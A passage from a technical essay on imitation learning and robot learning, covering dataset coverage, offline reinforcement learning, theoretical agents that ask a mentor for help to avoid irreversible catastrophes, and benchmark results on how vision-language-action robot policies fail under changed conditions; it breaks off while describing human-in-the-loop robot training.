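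For unstable machines, the demonstrations have to change. In *noise injection*, software adds a small random disturbance to each command while the expert is acting. The machine drifts off the expert's usual path, and the expert brings it back. The recording includes the expert's intended action but not the disturbance. This removes one of Pomerleau's objections to deliberate swerving, that the network would learn to swerve too, but swerving in traffic is still dangerous.

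Zhang and colleagues prove that if half the demonstrations are ordinary and half have noise of size σ, the policy's squared error in use is at most of order T/σ² times its squared training error. This bound grows linearly with T rather than exponentially. More noise helps, up to a limit that depends on how smoothly the machine and the expert respond. The ordinary half is useful because noisy runs drift away from the expert's path, and the policy also needs data from the path itself.

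On HalfCheetah, clones trained with enough noise in the expert's actions did about as well as DAgger, even though the expert supplied all the data in one batch and never labelled the clones' own states. Clones trained on the disturbed actions instead of the intended ones failed when the noise was large.

This kind of noise covers only states close to those the expert visited. An agent can learn from it how to return to the expert's route, but is unlikely to discover a very different and better one. The proof also assumes smooth dynamics, which may not hold when a robot touches or lets go of something. The researchers caution that noise may be unsuitable for highly dexterous work.

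### A ratio for missing data

Reinforcement learning theorists often measure coverage with the *concentrability coefficient*. This is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often a policy visits a state to how often the data do:

C = max over s of d(s) / μ(s),

where d(s) is the share of the policy's time that it spends in state s, and μ(s) is that state's share of the data. When the learner also has to compare actions, the ratio runs over pairs of states and actions.

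Suppose a driving policy spends 10% of its time at junctions, but only 0.01% of the data come from junctions. The ratio of the first share to the second is 1,000. If the policy is wrong at every junction and right everywhere else, its error rate is only 0.0001 on the data but 0.1 in use. In general, if C is the largest such ratio for any state, the error rate in use is at most C times the error rate on the data. The ratio also affects how much data the developer needs. Collecting 100 examples of junctions takes about 1,000 steps if the policy drives, but about a million steps from the existing source.

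If the data contain no junctions, the ratio is infinite. If this is because the source never visits them, more recordings from it won't add any, so someone has to change the source.

A low coefficient isn't always enough. The expert's own policy has C = 1, the best possible value, on a large sample of the expert's data, but the clones in Simchowitz and colleagues' examples fail after training on such data. Their small errors take them into neighbouring states that the expert never visits. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that continuous tasks need a stronger notion of coverage, one that includes states near the expert's path.

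### Distrusting thin evidence

*Offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded states, actions and rewards, without letting it act. The rewards let it identify the better actions in the data, so it may outperform the people whose choices it learned from. But its estimates for rarely tried actions are unreliable. Suppose the data contain 100 poor actions that each work 30% of the time, with three recorded tries of each. The chance that at least one of them worked all three times is about 94%, so a learner that picks the action with the best average will probably pick a poor one that happened to work each time it was tried.

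An agent that could act would soon find out, just as Denrell and March's learners correct their overestimates by trying the option again. An offline learner never tries anything, so its overestimates persist. The usual protection is *pessimism*, a rule of distrusting actions that the data cover thinly. One simple version scores each action as

average reward − c/√n,

where n is the number of recorded tries and c sets the degree of caution. With c = 1, an action that worked in all three of its tries scores 1 − 0.58 = 0.42. An action that worked 700 times in 1,000 scores 0.70 − 0.03 = 0.67, so the learner prefers it. An action with no tries gets the lowest possible score.

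With pessimism, the data no longer have to cover every policy. If they cover one good policy well, the penalties along its path are small, and the learner can do nearly as well as that policy. The drawback is that the learner also rejects good actions that the guides seldom used. Even if the action with three tries works 95% of the time, the learner passes it over and never tries it again. With c = 0.5, the rare action would score 0.71 and the other 0.68, so the learner would choose the rare one. The designer who sets c therefore partly decides how strongly the agent avoids actions that the guides seldom used.

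### How a clone can be narrower than its guides

A clone can also miss actions that its guides sometimes took. Suppose the guides take some action 5% of the time in a certain state, and the recordings contain ten visits to that state. The chance that the action never appears in the recordings is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If it doesn't appear, a clone that reproduces the observed frequencies will never take it in that state.

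This matters most when developers plan to improve the clone with reinforcement learning. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) shows that on some problems with too few demonstrations, the clone has at least an even chance of leaving out an action it needs to match the demonstrator. Reinforcement learning can't fix this, however long it runs, because the clone never tries the action and so never receives a reward for it.

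A clone that acts at random now and then can try an action missing from the demonstrations, but it also makes mistakes in states where the demonstrations left little doubt about what to do. To keep the clone's performance, the developer has to make random actions so rare that the clone hardly ever tries the missing one.

Wagenmaker and colleagues instead add variety where the data are thin. Suppose there are A possible actions, and the recordings contain N visits to a state and Nₐ uses of action a there. An ordinary clone takes the action with probability Nₐ/N. The *posterior* policy takes it with probability

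(Nₐ + 1) / (N + A),

which is the average over everything the demonstrator's behaviour might have been, given the recordings, if every behaviour was equally likely beforehand. With four possible actions, an action that is absent from ten visits gets 1/14, or about 7%. If it is still absent after 1,000 visits, it gets about 0.1%.

The method mixes a small share of this policy into the ordinary clone. With a share of one tenth, the agent takes the action missing from ten visits about once in 140 visits instead of never. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that the mixture's performance guarantee is of the same order as the clone's, and that no method with this guarantee can cover the demonstrator's actions much better.

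Robot arms have continuous actions, so the practical version can't count them. Instead, it trains many predictors on resampled versions of the demonstrations. Before training the policy, it adds more noise to the recorded actions where the predictors disagree.

In 16 simulated kitchen tasks, the ordinary clone and the posterior version started with similar success rates, 22.2% and 23.5%. The researchers let each practise 1,000 times per task, trained a network on the results to rate actions, and then had the robot take the highest-rated of several proposals. Success rose to 33.1% for the ordinary clone and 55.1% for the posterior version. A clone trained with equal noise in every state reached 43.1%.

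They also gave a real robot arm ten demonstrations of putting corn in a pot. After 100 practice attempts, the ordinary clone succeeded in 5 of 20 trials and the posterior version in 13. At picking up a banana, which was not in the demonstrations, the clone succeeded in 10 of 20 trials after practice and the posterior version in 16. The samples are small, but the results are consistent with the simulations.

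A further test suggests that the posterior version did better mainly because it had a wider range of actions to choose from after practice, rather than because its practice was broader. On a simulated lifting task, it succeeded 81.3% of the time with ratings from its own practice and 82.7% with ratings from the ordinary clone's practice. The ordinary clone succeeded 68.1% of the time with its own ratings.

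Ordinary success rates can hide this breadth. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) measures it in robot policies with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A policy that always succeeds from half the starting positions and never from the others has an average pass@k of 50% for every k. One that succeeds 10% of the time from every position scores 10% with one attempt, 65% with ten and almost 100% with a hundred. A developer would rather deploy the first policy today, but the second gives reinforcement learning successes to strengthen from every starting position. According to the paper, pass@k does not always predict which policy will be best after further training, since that also depends on the algorithm and the task. Researchers study the coverage of language models in a similar way.

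### Networks that generalise beyond their data

If each distinct image counts as a separate state, the concentrability coefficient is infinite for almost any robot with a camera, because the robot will hardly ever receive exactly the same image twice. Yet networks often steer well on new images by treating them like similar old ones, which the coefficient doesn't account for. Theorists can group similar states and compute the ratio for each group, but the result then depends on which states count as similar. For example, ALVINN's network relied on which side the ditch was on, and nothing in its training data showed that this was the wrong feature.

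Generalisation can also give later training a useful starting point. In *ADEPT* (2026), a robot hand first learned to grasp objects through reinforcement learning. It then failed every time it tried to pick up a plate, but its attempts brought it close to useful contact. Upside-down plates were harder still, since the hand had to flip them and grasp them again. Further reinforcement learning taught it both skills.

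This doesn't contradict Wagenmaker and colleagues' proof, which concerns clones that give the missing action zero probability. A policy with continuous noise usually gives nearby actions at least a small chance. *ADEPT* still predicts that tasks with little in common with the first stage will need broader preparation. Further training can also easily destroy the starting behaviour. On a peg-insertion task, all five training runs reached the final level of difficulty with a low learning rate, and all five collapsed when the researchers raised it a hundredfold.

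If the coefficient is infinite, there is at least one state where the data give no guarantee of how the policy will perform. The policy may work there or fail badly, and developers have to test it to find out. Gao and colleagues recommend testing robot policies on critical changes of state and on stopping under abnormal conditions, as well as on following instructions.

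## Theory of asking for help: exploring when some mistakes cannot be undone

Developers can test a policy in states that its training data missed only if failure there is acceptable. A surgical robot that cuts an artery may not get another attempt, and DAgger's labels would come too late to help. For such cases, theorists have studied agents that can ask a mentor before they act, and have worked out how safe these agents can be and how many questions they need to ask.

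### Guarantees that assume a second chance

Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees try every kind of behaviour and see what works. The guarantees usually concern *regret*, the gap between the reward an agent collects while learning and the reward a reference policy would have collected. In a typical result, regret grows more slowly than the number of steps T, so the average regret per step approaches zero. An agent can achieve this despite many bad mistakes early on, if later steps can make up for them.

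*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) uses a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to show what goes wrong when an agent can't ask for help. The agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent isn't told which is which. The first choice is final, so the agent can't try both, and no algorithm can do better than guess.

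Theorists usually exclude this problem by assumption. Some reset the agent after every episode, as a driving simulator does after a crash. Others assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can always recover. A third, less obvious approach is to compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current state. By that standard, an agent in Hell, where all its remaining actions are equally bad, performs perfectly.

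### Chances that multiply

An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only about a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 steps, because 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. After 5,000 steps the chance is below 1%.

Making mistakes rarer is not always enough to keep an agent safe. Suppose an agent makes √T mistakes in T steps, and each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Over 10,000 steps it makes 100 mistakes and has about a 37% chance of avoiding a catastrophe. Over a million steps its error rate is ten times lower, but it makes 1,000 mistakes and that chance falls to about 0.004%. A useful guarantee therefore has to limit the total risk, not just the average risk per step.

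Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, built a model around this requirement. At each step t, the agent observes an input xₜ and either chooses an action itself or asks the mentor, in which case it takes the mentor's action. The payoff μₜ(x, y) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step if the agent takes action y on input x, given that no catastrophe has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of getting through the whole run, and regret is

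R = ∏ μₜ(xₜ, mentor's action) − ∏ μₜ(xₜ, agent's action).

If the mentor would survive with probability 0.99 and the agent with probability 0.97, the regret is 0.02. The aim is for total regret to approach zero as T grows, while the agent asks about a shrinking share of inputs. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers. It never observes the payoffs, because in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

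To use an answer more than once, the agent has to apply it to similar inputs. The model therefore assumes *local generalisation*: for any two inputs x and x′,

|μₜ(x, mentor's action in x) − μₜ(x, mentor's action in x′)| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

If the mentor has shown what to do in a similar situation, doing the same here is almost as safe as asking again. The constant L sets how quickly copying becomes less safe as the situations become less alike.

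### Why a few questions are not enough in general

Even with this assumption, the first result is negative. If the agent asks about a vanishing share of inputs, its worst-case regret approaches 1, which means the mentor is certain to survive and the agent is almost certain not to.

The proof takes inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and divides this range into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, most of all in the middle of the section. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent work out the safe action in another, so the agent has to guess in any section where it hasn't asked for help.

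For example, with a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and L = 1, the wrong action adds at most 0.005 percentage points to the risk at any step, and half that on average. But at least nine tenths of the sections contain no question, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of those. After about 450,000 slightly dangerous steps, its chance of having survived is roughly 1 in 77,000.

The proof needs more sections than questions but fewer sections than steps. With one section for every step, the sections would be so narrow that local generalisation would keep the danger tiny, and the agent would survive with a probability of at least 61% even if it were wrong every time. The proof still works if the agent knows L and all the inputs in advance, because the agent's only problem is not knowing the mentor's policy.

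### When asking is enough

The mentor's policy in this construction can be arbitrarily complicated, whereas the positive result requires it to come from a known class of policies simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs on which policies in the class can produce every possible combination of two actions. For example, the class of policies "brake if the obstacle is closer than some fixed distance" has a VC dimension of 1. For a single obstacle, some of these policies brake and others don't, but none brakes for the farther of two obstacles and ignores the nearer one. In the construction with sections, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, which grows without limit.

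A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are somewhat random and not too concentrated in any one place. If an adversary can choose each input exactly, the theorem requires a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the number of mistakes the adversary can force the best possible learner to make. This condition is stricter, and even the braking policies don't meet it, although Plaut and colleagues give a separate algorithm that works for those policies.

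With two possible actions, the main algorithm works as follows:

1. Replace the class of policies with a finite list that approximates it, and give each policy on the list the same weight.
2. At random steps, ask the mentor, and reduce the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. At other steps, pick a policy at random in proportion to its weight, and see which action it proposes.
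4. Before taking that action, look for a similar earlier input where the mentor, when asked, took the same action. If there is none within a set distance, ask the mentor and save the answer. Otherwise, act.

The second and third steps limit how often the agent disagrees with the mentor. The fourth limits how much regret each disagreement can add, since the agent acts alone only when the mentor took the same action somewhere nearby. The total regret is at most the number of mistakes multiplied by the most that one mistake can add. If the agent makes 200 mistakes and each adds at most 0.002% to the risk, the total is at most 0.4%.

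Total risk can shrink as T grows, even though each extra step can only add to it. This is because the designers choose the distance in the fourth step to suit the planned length of the run, so an agent meant to run longer uses a stricter standard of similarity from the beginning.

### When actions change what comes next

The 2024 model compares the agent and the mentor on the same inputs. If the agent has gotten itself into a bad state, it is compared with a mentor who starts from that state, so the comparison does not count the agent's failure in getting there. The model also covers only survival, not whether the agent gets anything useful done.

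Plaut and colleagues removed both limits in 2025. In their setup, the agent and the mentor start from the same state and follow their own paths, and regret is the difference between their total rewards. In Heaven or Hell, an agent that picks the wrong door while the mentor picks the right one loses almost the maximum possible reward.

The proof splits this regret into two parts by imagining that the mentor takes over in every state the agent reaches:

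- The first part is the mentor's reward on the mentor's own path minus the mentor's reward in the agent's states. It measures how much worse the agent's states are.
- The second part is the mentor's reward in the agent's states minus the agent's actual reward there. It measures how much worse the agent's actions are.

Plaut and colleagues show that an algorithm that avoids catastrophe in the earlier sense keeps both parts small. If δ bounds the total harm in that model, the regret over T steps is at most (T + 1)δ. With δ = 0.01 and 10,000 steps, the agent gives up at most about 100 units of reward out of a possible 10,000. Under the same kind of learnability condition, the average regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both approach zero as T grows, even with no resets and infinitely many possible states.

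### Agents that defer when their models disagree

Other theorists give the agent explicit hypotheses and make it cautious when they disagree. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that assigns probabilities to many possible models of the world. It keeps the most probable models, adding them until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 99%. It then scores each plan by the lowest reward it would bring in any of these models, and prefers the highest-scoring plan. To decide whether to defer to a mentor, the agent draws a world model and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. If the mentor would do better in that world than the agent's own cautious plan, by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The agent also defers if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

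In the long run, this agent does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring approaches zero. With β high enough, it also probably never causes an event that has not happened before, even if the designers don't know how to describe the event. The proof uses, for any such event E, an imaginary world that is identical to the real one until E happens and gives zero reward forever after. The agent can't rule out this world before E happens, because its observations would be the same in both. If β is high enough to keep the imaginary world in the set, any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero from then on.

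However, β must be very high for the guarantee to be useful. The chance that the guarantee fails is at most (1 − β) divided by the probability that the agent initially gave to the imaginary world. If that initial probability was one in a million, β must be 99.999999% to bring the bound down to 1%. The full calculation is also intractable except with very simple sets of models, so the agent is an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

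*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies a similar idea to an agent that only imitates a demonstrator. The agent keeps several plausible models of the demonstrator and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. Suppose that under one model a driver brakes 70% of the time and steers 30%, while under another the driver brakes 40% and steers 60%. The agent then brakes 40% of the time, steers 30% and asks 30%. As evidence rules out wrong models, the remaining ones come to agree, and the agent comes to ask only rarely.

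In a toy example, the demonstrator worked for a travel agency and chose restaurants for three fussy clients, who quit if the choices clearly stopped matching their tastes. The agent began with about half a million possible models of the demonstrator. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, no client quit, and the agent asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or on about 4% of the recommendations it had to make.

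The proven bounds are far weaker than this performance. Cohen and colleagues show that if an event is unlikely enough with the demonstrator in charge, it remains unlikely with the imitator in charge. But the demonstrator's risk may have to be astronomically small for the bound to be informative. The result also requires the true demonstrator to be among the agent's models, which Cohen and colleagues concede is unrealistic in many settings because any computational model of a person will be somewhat wrong.

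### Abstaining when there is no mentor

An agent without a mentor may still be able to do nothing. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent whose policy already works on familiar inputs. For each new input, the agent either *commits* by following that policy or *abstains* for a reward of zero. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, and committing is worthwhile at the most familiar input.

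Suppose every input is at distance T from that familiar point, and committing always earns 1 in one possible world but 1 − LT in another. The agent can learn which world it is in only by committing. With L = 1 and T = 1,000, a single attempt in the bad world loses 999, while abstaining in all 1,000 rounds in the good world forgoes 1,000. So no algorithm can guarantee that average regret approaches zero. Safe exploration has to begin close enough to what the agent knows that a mistake there is tolerable.

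When some inputs are close enough, the algorithm draws a *trusted region* around the familiar point and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cells and commits in each cell until the results show that committing there is harmful. The region's radius is ln T, about 6.9 for 1,000 steps, so with L = 1 the loss from a single trial is roughly 7 at most. If the inputs come independently from a fixed distribution, average regret approaches zero, though slowly when many inputs fall far outside the region.

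This agent does explore, and it can discover things that no guide knew. But it learns nothing about inputs beyond the boundary, which the designers set. The designers must also be right that doing nothing is safe. For a program that reads X-rays, abstaining may mean leaving the image to a doctor, but for a car in the fast lane it could mean stopping in traffic.

### What the agent inherits from its mentor

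The guarantees for agents with mentors are all relative to the mentor's performance. If a mentor has a 60% chance of getting through a task without catastrophe, an agent with a regret of 0.01 has a 59% chance, which formally counts as a very good result. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application altogether if no such mentor exists.

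The mentor doesn't need to understand a danger to protect the agent from it. Suppose a cook knows nothing about bacteria but puts leftover rice in the fridge out of habit. The habit protects an agent that follows this cook. If the cook instead leaves the rice out overnight, the agent may learn to do that too, and the algorithm has no way to find out that it is dangerous. So the guarantee doesn't cover an unrecognised danger that the mentor's own actions lead into.

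Deferring to a supervisor's choices has an advantage over relying on the supervisor to watch and step in. Cohen and Hutter point out that a supervisor may not recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even one so complicated that they would never have carried it out themselves. An agent that defers to the supervisor's choices benefits because the supervisor wouldn't choose such a sequence, even if they wouldn't know to object to it.

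But the mentor's answers may be worse in some states than in others. An agent's mistakes can take it to places where the mentor has little experience, and the 2024 guarantee compares the agent with whatever the mentor would do there. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' study, participants who took over a stuck robot often left it further from its goal, so this is a real concern with human mentors.

An agent can sometimes do better than its mentor. In Cohen and Hutter's example, a mentor flips a fair coin to choose between "heads", which earns 1, and "tails", which earns ½. The pessimistic agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, but heads is still an action the mentor takes. As β approaches 1, the agent almost certainly never takes an action that the mentor would never take. An agent mentored by Go professionals from before 2016 could learn to choose better among the moves they played,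 but it would not play any move they would never have played. This gap comes from both the mentor's habits and the designers' choice of β.

Plaut and colleagues also describe a 2019 result by Kosoy, in which an agent approaches the best possible reward even though its mentor isn't optimal. The mentor must take only safe actions and have some chance of taking the best one. The agent can therefore do better than a mentor who rarely makes the best choice, but the result doesn't cover a mentor who never makes it.

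### How well the other assumptions hold up

Local generalisation is a stronger assumption than it looks, because dangers can begin abruptly. Plaut and colleagues discuss spots on an X-ray that measure 3 and 3.1 millimetres. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 millimetres, an agent that compared spots only by size would treat very different cases as nearly the same. They answer that a good representation would place these two cases far apart. The agent needn't construct that representation itself, but it needs accurate distances from it. Making L large also allows for abrupt dangers, but the bound on regret is proportional to L. If something goes from harmless to fatal within a millimetre, L is at least 1,000 per metre. Without an assumption like local generalisation, a single wrong action may be fatal, and Plaut and colleagues prove that catastrophe is then unavoidable in the worst case, even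 with a learnable class of policies and fairly random inputs.

The agent also has to be able to tell from the distances when an input is unfamiliar. I think the theory is furthest from practice here. In a blind spot like Ramakrishnan and colleagues' ambulance, the measured distance may be small, in which case the agent doesn't ask for help. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm in effect needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has.

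Another difficulty is the number of questions the agent asks. In the 2025 result it grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring constant factors, a million steps would require about 32,000 questions for one dimension, 530,000 for ten and 930,000 for a hundred. The share of steps on which the agent asks still approaches zero eventually, but a camera image has far more than a hundred dimensions unless the agent can compress it. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with recorded data could reduce the number of questions considerably, since the agent would no longer have to learn everything by asking.

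*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that has no contact with an expert during training but, once in use, has to decide under new conditions when to hand control to one. The paper's benchmark, YRC-Bench, uses simulated experts to compare methods for learning when to do so.

A real mentor also takes time to answer, whereas in the theory the agent asks and receives an answer within the same step, before its environment changes. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 60 metres while a remote operator looks at the screen for two seconds. The car would have to detect the problem at least that far ahead, or have something safe to do in the meantime.

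## Robot experiments: demonstrations, solo practice and human intervention

Most robots that learn from demonstrations have no mentor to ask after deployment, so their behavior in unfamiliar states depends on how well their training carries over. Researchers can measure this by taking a policy that does well on a standard set of tasks and testing it under changed conditions.

Many recent tests use *vision-language-action models*, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Developers train them first on broad collections of images, text and robot recordings, then on demonstrations of particular tasks. LIBERO is a popular set of simulated tasks for these models, such as putting a bowl in a drawer and closing it. Several models complete more than 90% of the tasks under the usual conditions.

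### Performance under changed conditions

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, altering seven conditions one at a time. The table gives the average drop in success rate across all ten, in percentage points, and the success rates of two of them. Without any changes, π0 succeeds 94.2% of the time and OpenVLA-OFT 97.1%.

| What changed | Average loss, ten models | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
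|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 62 points | 15.8% | 59.7% |
| Arm's starting pose | 60 | 6.6% | 37.2% |
| Image noise | 40 | 79.4% | 76.7% |
| Object layout | 30 | 70.4% | 77.1% |
| Lighting | 30 | 79.6% | 85.8% |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 61.0% | 81.5% |
| Background textures | 23 | 78.5% | 92.4% |

Some of these changes were large, such as a camera placed twice as far from the scene. Others are hard to avoid in practice, such as an arm that starts from a slightly different position. When Fei and colleagues combined changes in pairs, OpenVLA-OFT did worse than the separate effects predicted, so testing one change at a time probably makes policies look more robust than they are.

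*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test of seven models under 22 kinds of disturbance, each at three strengths. The models' average success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. Covering 10–40% of the camera image did the most damage, leaving models with 33% of their normal success on average. Errors in the robot's reading of its own hand position were the next most damaging, leaving 39%. Delaying each movement by one to five steps left 48%. Extra objects in the scene did the least harm, leaving 78%.

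Models differed sharply around these averages. When the researchers added an irrelevant clause to the instruction, two models kept less than 2% of their normal success rate even in the mildest version, while the other five kept about 60 to 73%. All seven could do the same LIBERO tasks, so some of the difference must come from how developers built and trained each model.

Not every drop in these tests is a blind spot, since even a person might fail with 40% of the image covered. Both benchmarks also score only task completion, so they don't measure whether a model became less confident as conditions got worse, which could at least let it stop.

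### Changes of appearance and changes of action

Moving the camera changes what the robot sees but not the movements its arm has to make. If the arm starts in a different pose or the target object has moved, the robot needs different movements. Varied training data may help more with camera changes than with changes in starting pose or object position.

Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 successful runs under varied conditions and trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them. The success rate with a changed camera viewpoint rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with a changed starting pose it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. A likely explanation is that a new viewpoint only requires the network to read the image differently, whereas a new pose requires movements it has rarely or never made. The researchers didn't test this explanation. They also used the same software to vary the training data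 and the test, so the camera result may not extend to other kinds of change.

The layout tests also suggest that the models had learned fixed movements to where the target usually was. Five models did almost as well when the researchers added distracting objects, but their success fell sharply when the target was in a different place.

Some models hardly used the instruction either. OpenVLA-OFT's success on one group of tasks was almost unchanged when the instruction was left blank. When the researchers asked for the tomato sauce in a scene where the task had always been to pick up the alphabet soup, models tended to go for the soup anyway, and success fell nearly to zero. The scene alone had been enough to identify the task during training, so "follow the instruction" and "do the task that goes with this scene" both fitted the data, much as two rules fitted the three block combinations in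 Liquin and Gopnik's experiment. Demonstrations of different tasks in the same scene would have ruled out the second rule, so whoever designed the dataset is responsible for this gap.

The choice of sensors can also create or remove a gap. OpenVLA-OFT normally uses images from two cameras, one on the robot's wrist and one outside the robot. After the outside camera moved, this version succeeded 59.7% of the time, compared with 16.8% for a version that used only the outside camera.

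### Why developers still start with people

When a task has many steps, rewards may come too rarely for robots to avoid these failures by learning on their own.

For *Habitat-Web* (2022), Ramrakhya, Undersander and colleagues had online workers steer a virtual robot through scanned houses. One task was to find an object, pick it up, find a named piece of furniture and put the object on it. An agent trained to imitate about 9,500 demonstrations succeeded 17.5% of the time with objects and furniture in new positions. The success rate of an agent trained by reinforcement learning, with extra rewards for exploring and for getting closer to the target, stayed at 0%. People succeeded 89.1% of the time.

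The choice of demonstrator mattered a great deal. The researchers also trained a clone on computed shortest paths, which went straight to the object and then to the furniture. These paths solved the task perfectly, but the clone succeeded only 1.7% of the time. The planner already knew where the object was, so its paths didn't show how to search for it. They covered 9.2% of the floor area on average, compared with 26.5% for people, who had to look for things.

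The clone of the human demonstrators still performed poorly. Its success rate fell to 8.3% in houses it had never seen, while people reached 94.9%. The comparison used one reward design and methods from 2022, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning can't do the task. On a simpler task, finding an object without moving it, a clone trained on 70,000 human demonstrations succeeded 35.4% of the time and the best reinforcement learning agent 34.6%.

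### One demonstration followed by practice

Since then, developers have also been able to start with models that are already fairly skilled at handling objects. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University asked how much human guidance such a model needs for a new task. They gave a vision-language-action model called π0.5 a single demonstration and then let it practise without help, a method they call MIDAS.

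It has two stages:

1. Train π0.5 to copy the demonstration. It now tends to approach the right objects in the right order, but often fumbles the grasp or the alignment.
2. Freeze this clone and add a small network that sees each movement the clone proposes and can replace it. Train only the small network, using reinforcement learning.

In the second stage, the robot loses one point at every step until it completes the task. A *critic*, another network, learns to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action a in state s. After each step, training moves the estimate toward

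r + γQ(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ discounts later rewards as before. The critic thus gradually learns which early movements lead to success. The small network proposes several movements, the software adjusts each in the direction that raises the critic's estimate, and the network learns to produce the better ones.

This could easily go wrong at the start, because a clone of one demonstration may succeed in only 2 to 5% of its attempts. The small network therefore first learns to repeat the clone's proposed actions, so that its first attempts aren't random. The method also stores successful attempts separately and overrepresents them in the critic's training data, which would otherwise consist almost entirely of failures.

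Kowshik and colleagues tested MIDAS on LIBERO-Long, a group of ten LIBERO tasks with several steps each. Before the demonstration, π0.5 failed every time. The table gives average success rates:

| Training | Success on LIBERO-Long |
|---|---|
| No demonstration, no practice | 0% |
| Practice without a demonstration | 0% |
| One demonstration | 33.5% |
| One demonstration, then copying its own successes | 39.0% |
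| One demonstration, then MIDAS practice | 91.2% |

On the hardest task to copy, putting a tin of soup and some tomato sauce in a basket, success rose from 4.0% to 82.7%. So the demonstration was necessary, but it gave the robot only a rough idea of the task, and the robot became reliable mostly through its own attempts.

Training the robot to copy its own successes helped much less, because it only made the robot more likely to do things it already did. At one critical moment where the clone usually failed, MIDAS had learned movements far from anything the clone proposed, while a policy trained to copy its own successes stayed close to the clone. The researchers examined only this moment, but the result fits Wagenmaker and colleagues' proof that practice can't strengthen an action the clone never takes. MIDAS avoids that limit because its small network can choose movements that the clone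 would not.

Practice still needs an occasional success to build on. In a second simulator, RoboCasa, MIDAS raised average success on three kitchen tasks from 22.2% to 89.3%. On a fourth, loading a cup and a bowl into a dishwasher and closing it, neither the clone nor any of the practice methods ever succeeded. The researchers left this task out of the average. Including it would lower the 89.3% to about 67%.

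A real robot with two arms also attempted two tasks. After one demonstration, it put a knife and a doughnut on a plate in 27% of trials. After five to six hours of practice, it succeeded in 80%. On a block-sorting task, success rose from 40% to 67%. Each figure comes from only 15 trials.

### What widening the starting positions adds

The improvement disappeared when Kowshik and colleagues swapped the starting positions of two objects in each of five LIBERO-Long tasks. The cloned policies had averaged 38.9% on these tasks and the MIDAS policies 88.7%, but both fell to 0% after the swap.

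Changes of colour, texture and wording did little harm, probably because both policies use the same frozen image and language network from π0.5. Losses were much larger in LIBERO-Plus, but Kowshik and colleagues did not move the camera in this test. Replacing an object with one of the same kind but a different shape had mixed effects. When the same grasp still worked, as with a different bowl, MIDAS's success rate fell only from 98.7% to 90.7%. With a different mug, it fell from 89.3% to 20.7%. Both policies failed when the replacement was a completely different kind of object.

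If responsibility lies with whoever could have closed the gap, the designers are mainly responsible for the robot's failure after the objects were swapped. Every practice attempt began with the objects in roughly their usual places, and the robot had no way to start an attempt with them swapped.

The researchers therefore varied the starting positions during practice. They gradually widened the range from small changes, so that the robot could extend what it had learned to objects slightly farther away or turned slightly more. In tests, the largest shifts moved objects by 20 centimetres and turned them by about 14 degrees. Under these shifts, the policy recovered most of the performance of a clone trained on 50 demonstrations, without new demonstrations.

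Gradual widening works because each new position is close to one the robot can already handle, so the robot still succeeds sometimes and can learn from those successes. If the new position requires a different grasp, the robot may never succeed, however gradually the range widens. Kowshik and colleagues report that performance declined as the range grew, and that widening couldn't produce behaviour that the initial policy lacked. They leave open whether a robot needs one demonstration for each distinct way of doing a task, and what should count as a distinct way.

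The tasks mostly involve picking things up and putting them down, which was probably common in π0.5's earlier training data. So the "one demonstration" comes on top of a very large amount of human-chosen data. Tasks such as assembly or tool use might need many more demonstrations.

### Training with a person ready to take over

Some tasks are too delicate for this kind of practice. A robot that has to push a memory module into its slot may jam it, or move around near the slot without ever getting it in. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced HIL-SERL (human-in-the-loop sample-efficient robotic reinforcement learning), which keeps a person on hand for such moments.

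Training works as follows:

1. A person records some demonstrations of the task, which go into a demonstration store.
2. The robot tries the task with its current policy while the person watches. If the robot gets stuck or heads for trouble, the person takes over with a hand-held controller, moves it to a better position and lets go.
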